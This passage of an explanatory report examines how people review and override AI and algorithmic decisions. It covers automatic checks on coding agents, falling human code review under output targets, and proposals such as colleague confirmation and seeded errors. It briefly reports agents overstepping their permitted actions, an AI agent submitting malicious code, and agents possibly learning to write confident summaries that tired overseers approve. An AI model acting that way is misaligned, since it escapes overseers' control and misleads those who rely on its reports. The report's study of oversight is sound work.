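Anthropic responded by taking the person out of most of these decisions. On 14 August 2026 it made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic says customers using its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes, but those customers may already have been the most productive.

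The automatic check makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The company acknowledged that the check is arguably worse than a person who carefully examines every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Doubling the output

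Employers have also put pressure on developers' reviews of each other's code by setting output targets. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told staff to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes the change part of the product.

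*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use multiplied an individual's output by about 1.5. They attribute the rest of the increase to company-wide changes.

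| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. If reviewers had tried to read everything in the same number of hours, they would have had less than a third as much time per line.

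The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold, as the total tripled and the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%. Part of this increase came from the company's decision, late in the period, to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

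Under an output target like this one, checking reduces a reviewer's own output even if nobody minds an override. A reviewer who spends an hour on a colleague's code has an hour less to write her own, and if she rejects it, neither of them gets credit for a merged pull request. He and colleagues did not study whether reviewers felt this pressure or whether managers ever criticised them for slowing work down. Some other employers have been more explicit about the consequences of resisting AI. The paper cites reports that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

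The merge rate is an ambiguous sign of how strict the reviewers were. The researchers call the fall from 91% to 85% slight, but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more, or programmers may have abandoned more of their own code because AI had made it easy to produce. Either way, the company does not appear to have merged everything it was offered.

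Less human review did not lead to an obvious rise in mistakes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow a piece of AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have caught few serious errors, or the errors may not have shown up yet. Counts of reversals and quick fixes miss security holes, faults that customers find months later, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, so He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

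The company's reviewers also do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than human-written code. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as human-written ones to get a human review, but they received 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to merge after the review began. Workload and company policy explain the loss of human review better than a growing reluctance to contradict the AI does.

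### Code in public

Companies that build AI show a similar pattern in the code they publish. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use.

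That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so it may come from who submits AI-written code rather than how reviewers treat it. Review was much rarer for people the paper calls fleet operators, apparently those who run many agents at once. In repositories that stayed active throughout, their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to a median of 40%, but half of their changes had already lacked such a review before coding agents were in common use. These repositories also may not reflect how the same companies check their most important internal code.

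*On Autopilot?* (2026), a separate study of open-source software, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little previous responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although newcomers would seem to need more checking. A maintainer who does review the code can still prevent serious harm, as one did by refusing malicious code from an AI agent in a 2026 incident involving the UK AI Security Institute.

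## Proposals for structuring the authority to override

An employer that can discourage overrides can also make them easier, divide the decision between two people, or check how well its staff decide. Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed many rules of this kind. Each affects the catch rate, the false override rate, the blame for mistakes, or the feedback that reviewers and employers get. A rule that improves one of these can easily make another worse.

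| Proposal | What it mainly changes | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for accepting as well as overriding | Catch rate | Classroom experiment |
| Protection for honest overrides | Blame | Accounts from industry, observation of work crews |
| Easier overrides towards caution | Blame, false override rate | Argument, though some such rules are in use |
| Judging before seeing the output | Catch rate | Experiments with conflicting results |
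| Confirmation by a colleague | Both rates | Arithmetic and experiments |
| Overriding only with proof or proven skill | False override rate | Experiment with AI reviewers |
| Withholding some recommendations | Blame | Theory, experiments, and field data on behaviour but not safety |
| Seeded errors and random re-examination | Feedback | Seeded errors in research studies, argument for routine use |
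| Public approval before adoption | Who answers for the result | Argument |

Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability in applications built on language models, says that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly taken place under simulated conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

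### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

An Allegheny caseworker has to write a reason when she overrides the score but not when she accepts it. Let a be the penalty for a wrong override, b the penalty for a wrong acceptance, and k the effort of writing a reason, all on the same scale. The requirement raises the probability of error above which she overrides the score from a/(a+b) to (a+k)/(a+b). If a and b are both 1 and k is 0.5, this threshold rises from 50% to 75%. Requiring a reason for either decision would bring it back to 50%, because k would apply to both choices and cancel out.

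The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested the remedy in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. The researchers designed four to be sound and four to be flawed, for example by citing invented references or recommending irrelevant data. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a reason each time.

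Students who gave reasons accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions than the others did (41% compared with 65%) and slightly more of the sound ones (86% compared with 81%), although the second difference could be due to chance.

The written reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed advice mostly wrote something vague, such as "it's reasonable", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. Perhaps requiring a reason helped mainly by slowing students down, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of thinking about a reason.

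Half of the suggestions were flawed, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a system that is wrong once in a hundred times. The extra time also matters more at work. Among students who did not accept everything, those writing reasons took a median of about five minutes over the eight suggestions, compared with two for the others. The difference is 22 seconds per suggestion, or about 61 hours for 10,000 suggestions. A reviewer with a long queue would soon paste in a standard sentence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) would therefore require officials to give their own reasons only in the highest-stakes decisions.

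### Protection for honest overrides

An employer can also reduce the penalty for a wrong override. If that penalty is four times the penalty for a wrong acceptance, a reviewer who cares only about blame will override only when she thinks the system is more than 80% likely to be wrong. Making the two penalties equal would lower that threshold to 50%. If the employer punished only wrong acceptances, the threshold would fall to zero and she would override everything.

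The usual compromise is to protect overrides made in good faith, meaning those a reviewer could reasonably defend given what she knew at the time. To defend one, she needs a note of what she knew, written before the outcome was known, because almost any override looks foolish once the system turns out to be right.

Dangerous industries have for decades given workers a similar power, called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that she believes is unsafe. The general duty clause in American workplace safety law does not give employees this power, according to the human-resources association SHRM, so it usually comes from the employer. In offshore oil, however, the federal regulator requires companies to have procedures for stopping work. SHRM quotes advice that workers who use the authority must be immune from all negative repercussions.

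Speakers at an offshore safety workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018), thought written policy mattered less than managers' behaviour. David Walker of the oil services company Halliburton said managers should thank a person who stops work even if she is wrong. He had worked with four organisations that celebrated stops that cost them millions of dollars. He also warned that one misplaced comment could destroy workers' trust for months or years. He saw middle managers, who have to balance safety against other business priorities, as the main source of the problem.

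How often workers use stop-work authority varies considerably. According to Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, the drilling and remediation company Cascade Environmental records about 30 stops a year and rewards employees who use the programme well. But the article also mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. In IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect*, a safety manager who had proposed such a policy at a construction company about ten years earlier could not recall anyone using it. These accounts don't show whether the policies work, because they don't report how many jobs were dangerous.

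The best evidence on what makes stopping easy comes from a three-month observational study of a water company, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021). A researcher rode along with six maintenance crews. The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew. They found this easy when they could see it as choosing the best way to get the job done, and did not think of it as a safety decision.

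Safety procedures sometimes led crews to consider stopping but rarely to stop. If a crew could not comply with a procedure, the next crew would probably face the same difficulty, so handing over the job seemed pointless. Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should give workers another way to complete the job, rather than rely only on policies and assertiveness training. They also point out that under a stop-work policy, workers may be blamed for carrying on because they had the authority to stop.

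For an office reviewer, the equivalent could be a button that sends a doubtful case to a colleague. She can press it without claiming that the system is wrong. But the colleague needs something the reviewer lacks, such as more time or access to other records. Otherwise, the handover will be as pointless as the water crews thought theirs would be.

At Toyota, a worker who notices a fault pulls the line-stop cord, or andon cord, to call a team leader, and the production line stops if they cannot fix the fault in time. The worker does not have to decide alone, and the team leader can usually look at the part and see whether the worker was right. A bank clerk who blocks a suspicious transfer, by contrast, may never find out whether the block was right. Toyota uses the cord alongside many other quality practices, so the company's success doesn't show how much the cord contributes.

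In the master's thesis *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) mentions the cord among several formal schemes that give authority to front-line workers. Greenshields interviewed six employees of safety-critical industries in Western Canada and concluded that such schemes work differently in practice from how organisations present them. The sample is small, but the conclusion is consistent with what happened at the construction company.

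### Easy to stop, hard to continue

An organisation could let reviewers make a system's decision more cautious on their own authority but require approval to make it riskier. A bank clerk, for example, could hold a payment that the software had cleared but would need a second signature to release one that it had blocked. The hospital rule that nurses need a doctor's approval to dismiss a sepsis alert follows the same principle.

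This rule makes sense if a mistake in the cautious direction does little harm and the organisation can correct it later. If the clerk holds 80 fraudulent payments and 495 honest ones, her mistakes cause 495 delays, most of which a phone call can end. The rule also makes it harder for a reviewer to let something dangerous through under pressure from a customer or manager.

Giving people the authority to stop a system fails as a safeguard when stopping is also dangerous. An automated car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. A coding agent interrupted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a water crew that walks away from a burst main leaves the street flooding. In medicine, withholding a treatment and giving one both carry risks, and the Nevada nurse feared the risk of giving one when an alert called for intravenous fluids. For these cases, the organisation needs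 to decide beforehand which state the system should return to, which may have to be something other than a halt.

People also disagree about which choice is cautious. Jailing a defendant protects the public but does him serious harm. Kentucky's lawmakers, who wanted fewer people in jail, asked judges to give a reason for departing from a recommendation to release someone. A rule that made it easy to override in favor of detention would have worked against that goal. An insurer might likewise call refusing to pay for care cautious, although the patient would see the refusal as the risk.

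Where reviewers already override towards caution too often, making such overrides easier will probably do more harm. The argument for treating overrides towards caution differently from overrides away from it is plausible for payments and perhaps for industrial machinery, but it needs evidence from each setting about what happens after a stop.

### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may persuade herself that it is right. The usual remedy is to have her record her own answer before seeing the system's, then let her revise it. Green calls this a promising direction for research. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend it because it prevents the system's answer from anchoring hers and leaves a record that others can examine.

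*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises the best-known experiment, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in 2021. Making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced their over-reliance on it, but they preferred and trusted designs without this requirement. Staff may therefore resent the more effective design.

Later medical evidence is less encouraging. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment did no better when they judged first, because they gave up right answers once the AI disagreed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar problem among pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, so the advice added nine errors overall. A more accurate AI would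 have improved the balance.

Having the reviewer judge first may still be worthwhile because it produces a record of disagreements and may give legal protection. But she does the whole job herself each time, so the employer saves very little labour.

### Asking a colleague to confirm each override

The reviewer described earlier catches 80% of a system's errors and overrides 5% of its correct outputs. If the system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, her review leaves 515 errors, 20 that she missed and 495 that she introduced.

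Now suppose that each override takes effect only if a colleague with the same abilities confirms it, without knowing what the reviewer decided. The colleague receives 575 cases, of which 80 are real errors. She confirms 80% of these, or 64, and 5% of the 495 false overrides, or about 25. The final total is

(100 − 64) + 25 = 61 errors.

Adding a colleague who reads fewer than 6% of the cases therefore makes a harmful review process useful, although 36 system errors now get through instead of 20.

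The total of 61 errors depends heavily on the two people making their mistakes independently. If they judge identically in 10% of cases, perhaps because they had the same training, and independently in the rest, the total rises to 106, slightly worse than having no review. If they judge identically in half of cases, it rises to 288. The gain over the unreviewed system disappears at about 9%. Even then, requiring the colleague's confirmation is much better than letting the reviewer override alone.

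An organisation that cares mostly about missed errors might prefer the opposite rule, under which either person can override. The colleague then also has to check the 9,425 cases that the reviewer accepted. Only four errors get past both of them, but they make about 965 false overrides. The AI Act's rule for remote biometric identification is similar, because two people must confirm a match and either can block it.

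The table shows the total harm under each rule when a false override does one unit of harm and the two people judge independently.

| Harm of a missed error | No review | One reviewer | Both must agree to override | Either can override |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 515 | 61 | 969 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 895 | 745 | 1,045 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 1,495 | 1,825 | 1,165 |

Requiring both people to agree to an override does the least harm when a missed error is less than about 29 times as harmful as a false override. Above that ratio, letting either person override does the least harm. With these rates, a single reviewer is never the best of these arrangements, although she costs less than two people.

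Experiments suggest that second opinions affect how often people follow wrong AI advice and reject good advice, but not in the way a confirmation rule is meant to. In three randomised experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation relied on the AI less, both when it was wrong and when it was right. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided the increase in rejections of good advice. One person still made each decision, so the experiments didn't test the effect of giving a colleague a veto.

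Research on AI reviewers gives an idea of how much blind spots overlap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and together they found 93. In the other seven cases, Litvak had deleted information from a paper, so there was no wrong statement to notice. Human colleagues may well share blind spots in the same way when the evidence they need is missing from the file. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when any one reviewer can raise an objection.

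In Allegheny, the supervisor who approves an override acts as a kind of second reviewer. Staff there still corrected many wrong scores, but the study did not measure what the supervisors contributed. Unlike the colleague in the calculation, the supervisor knows that the caseworker wants to override and writes the caseworker's appraisal, so her judgement is less independent and the caseworker risks more by asking. An employer could avoid both problems by mixing overridden cases with others and having an anonymous colleague review them.

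### Overriding only with proof or proven skill

Some reviewers are better than the system, at least in some cases, and an organisation could let only those reviewers override it. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a version of this with AI models in place of people. Each task offered seven policies, and the right choice was the one with the best overall result among those that met a fixed constraint. For each of 96 tasks, Ali gave the AI reviewer three prepared proposals to check separately: the right one, one that broke the constraint, and one that met it but was not the best.

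When the reviewer could override freely, it replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. This happened with both models Ali tried. Under a stricter rule, an override counted only if the reviewer showed that the proposal broke the constraint and that its own choice did not. A program checked this against the data. This rule preserved every correct proposal, and the reviewer repaired just as many violations.

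The rule led to worse choices when a proposal met the constraint but was not the best option. In a second task, choosing public projects, free override often improved such proposals. The stricter rule blocked these improvements, which reduced the share of best choices by 51 percentage points with one model and 88 with the other.

Ali also gave the AI reviewers an explicit choice to keep, replace or escalate each proposal. One model kept all 48 correct proposals but repaired only 27 of 48 violations. The other replaced every correct proposal, and neither escalated a single case. These models are fairly small, and people may well use an escalation option more sensibly, but offering the option does not guarantee that they will.

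A child-protection office could adopt a similar rule by letting caseworkers override a score whenever they can show that it left out a record. This would have covered the fault in Allegheny, where the score missed histories that were in the database. It would not help a caseworker who learned of a custody dispute by telephone and cannot prove it. Such knowledge is one of the best reasons for involving a caseworker, so requiring proof may block the overrides that depend on knowledge the system cannot supply.

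The alternative is to limit the authority to selected people instead of selected cases, but proving that someone is skilled enough takes a lot of data. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors reduces total errors only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 0.8% of the correct outputs. To be 95% confident of this, an employer would have to watch her handle about 370 correct outputs without wrongly overriding any. Skill is harder to measure in bail judges, because nobody knows what the people they detained would have done if released. Researchers found that about a tenth of judges beat the risk tool, but could not confidently identify which ones.

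### Withholding the recommendation

If the system gives no recommendation, the reviewer cannot get into trouble for contradicting it. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, withholding the recommendation is better when the system is unsure and the person's own information therefore counts for more. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a softer version in which the user decides whether and when to see the AI's output.

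There is good field evidence that recommendations change decisions. In Kentucky, judges released more defendants when the law added a recommendation to a risk level they already knew. This shows that withholding a recommendation would probably change decisions, but not that it would make them safer.

Withholding a very accurate system's answers leads to more mistakes. If the system withholds its answer in 100 ordinary cases, and people are right 80% of the time on their own, they will make about 20 mistakes where the system would have made one. The increase is smaller if the system withholds only its lowest-confidence answers, although people may find those cases hard too. Reviewers may also learn that a withheld answer means a borderline case and start treating it as a recommendation.

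### Seeded errors

A reviewer often cannot prove that her override prevented a loss. If her employer plants errors for her to catch, like the dangerous command that Anthropic showed its testers, the ones she overrides are certain to count in her favour. The employer has to make sure that no planted error takes effect.

The number of seeded errors needed to estimate a catch rate is

1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²,

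where s is the catch rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the usual factor for 95% confidence. For a catch rate of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 62. A margin of five points would require 246. An employer that tests a reviewer with 62 errors can tell that she is catching most of them, but cannot reliably distinguish her from a colleague who catches 75%.

If seeded errors make up 1% of her queue, she has to review 6,200 outputs before the employer has its estimate of her catch rate. Seeding more errors produces the estimate sooner, but it also makes errors more common than they would normally be. That may keep her more alert, which is good in itself, but the estimate will then overstate the share of errors she would catch without seeding.

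The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. Litvak says nobody knows how seeded errors compare with the mix of errors in real papers. Transposing two digits in a file is easy, but imitating an error nobody has thought of is much harder, so an employer could end up training its staff to find the kinds of errors it knows how to make.

Test results also depend on how much checking the reviewer can do. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that could look up only one line of a financial statement caught a third of the planted wrong figures, and one that could make nine lookups caught them all. A person probably also catches more errors with ten minutes per file than with one, so a test in a quiet week would overestimate how much a reviewer catches during a rush.

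Mitchell and colleagues call these seeded errors "canaries" and suggest that a worker who misses one could be given a break, different tasks or retraining. They warn that the data amount to workplace surveillance and that managers may use them in performance reviews. If staff are punished for missing a seeded error but not for false overrides, they will override anything that looks slightly odd. Seeded errors measure only the catch rate, so the employer needs another way to count false overrides.

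### Re-examining a random sample

One way to check a reviewer's decisions is to have a second person re-examine a random sample of them, without knowing what the system recommended or what the reviewer did. The sample has to include accepted outputs as well as overridden ones. Managers tend to look at overrides because these stand out. If they looked only at overrides in the example with 100 system errors, they would find that 86% of the overrides were wrong, but would learn nothing about the 20 errors the reviewer let through.

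Re-examining equal numbers of overridden and accepted cases does not solve this, because errors among the accepted cases are so rare. A sample of 100 overridden cases would contain about 14 right overrides and 86 wrong ones, while 100 accepted cases would contain 0.2 errors on average. The employer would have to re-examine about 1,400 accepted cases to have a 95% chance of finding an error. Seeding errors is therefore a better way to measure the catch rate, while re-examination is a better way to measure false overrides.

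An auditor also makes mistakes. If she is no better than the original reviewer and checks all 9,425 accepted cases, she will find 16 of the 20 real errors and object to about 470 correct decisions. An audit needs better information than the first review had, such as a laboratory result or a later outcome, or much more time for each file.

An organisation can sometimes arrange to learn outcomes that would normally remain unknown. A hospital could follow up a random group of patients whom both the doctor and the machine had cleared, as long as this did not expose healthy patients to much risk. That would address the problem described by de Véricourt and Gurkan, in which a doctor learns only from the biopsies she performs. A court, however, cannot detain people at random to test a risk tool.

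Reviewers' reasons for overriding a system can help its developers improve it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard record of each override that contains the original output, the change, the reviewer's name, her reason, and whether she refined the output or replaced the underlying decision. A system whose overrides mostly change only the wording has a different problem from one whose decisions people keep rejecting. But naming the reviewer also makes it easier to punish her, and staff may stop writing honest reasons if managers do so.

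### Why not set a target for the override rate?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes monitoring the override rate, which is the easiest figure to collect, and treats an official who never overrides as evidence of no meaningful oversight. That may be fair when the system is mediocre. But if a system is wrong 1% of the time, even a perfect reviewer who handles 100 cases has a 37% chance of never seeing an error to override.

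Staff could easily meet a minimum override rate without reading anything. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and staff who must override 1% of its outputs choose them at random. They would correct one error and create 99, raising the total to 198, while the report to management would make oversight appear to be working. They could also override cases where a change makes no difference, which would do less damage but would be no more useful.

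People who override a system for the sake of appearances may do worse than chance. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants in one group followed an AI's advice less, although they knew it was 85% accurate. The paper estimates that the answers they used instead were right only about 25% of the time. It links this behavior to earlier findings that workers sometimes choose a harder task to show their expertise.

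A maximum override rate has the opposite effect, because staff close to the limit will save their overrides for cases that might get them into trouble and let other errors through. According to former employees, naviHealth's target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days worked like such a limit.

The disagreement rate is more useful as a reason to investigate further. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether disagreement falls during a long session, or whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as many. Either change could mean that the reviewer's attention is fading, that the system has improved, or that the reviewer has learned which cases are simple. Seeded errors can help show which explanation is right.

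### Making the institution justify itself

All these rules still depend on a person noticing an error and acting on it. Green would instead put the main burden on the agency that wants to use the system, an approach he calls institutional oversight.

Green would first require the agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. He would prohibit some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate they become. For the rest, the agency would have to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy.

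If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it has to show that they can do so. Green suggests experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who will use the tool. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race.

The public or an elected body then reviews the report, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. Green bases this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to explain a surveillance technology to the City Council and discuss it at a public meeting before the council votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

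This would make it harder to blame a caseworker for failing at a task that nobody had shown to be possible. Green does not want complete immunity for staff, but he thinks their responsibility should depend on whether the agency should have used the tool and whether staff could reasonably have overseen it. The agency would have to reduce the blame for wrong acceptances and wrong overrides together. If it halves only the blame for wrong acceptances, a reviewer who started with equal penalties will raise her threshold for overriding from 50% to 67%.

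Tests before adoption also work poorly for systems with strong track records, because these systems so rarely make errors. No experiment can give participants the experience of working with a system that has been right for ten years. Allegheny's best evidence about its staff came from a software fault after the tool was in use, so monitoring after adoption may matter more than the first report.

Green's proposal covers government but not private insurers or software companies. It also relies on councils and commenters to ask the right questions, and he admits that involving the public properly remains difficult. A council could approve a popular but harmful tool. The surveillance ordinances show that cities can run such a process, but not that it improves human oversight.

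### Supporting the people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues focus on AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask the user for permission along the way. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who mostly approves an agent's work gets tired, loses track of what it is doing and gradually loses the skills needed to judge it. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, and the agent learns to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly.

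The proposals divide the work between developers and employers. Developers would let the agent take harmless steps without asking, group related changes so that the user can judge them together, and require explicit confirmation before an action with serious consequences. At important moments, the agent might ask the user what assumption their approval depends on. Employers would provide breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI so that somebody still knows how.

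Two further proposals concern incentives. The person who approves an output should not benefit from its approval, and the employer should remove volume targets that discourage careful checking. The software company that doubled its output would have to drop or at least change its count of merged pull requests. A developer who uses a coding agent on her own project cannot easily separate the roles, because she wants the work finished and is also the only person watching the agent.

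This position paper draws on studies of separate measures but doesn't test them in combination. The paper acknowledges that users may dislike designs that slow them down, and says that no single measure is enough. Several measures can also work against each other. For example, letting the agent take more steps unasked reduces fatigue but gives the user fewer chances to practise.

Small workshops suggest that overseers' experience of the job matters too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and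 a chance to compare notes with others doing the same job. The workshops did not test whether these changes would help people catch more errors.

Most of these supports cost money or slow the work, and the employer has to maintain them during long periods when the system makes no visible mistakes. *LAAF* notes that oversight depends on the institution's willingness to bear the cost of an override, which no design can guarantee.
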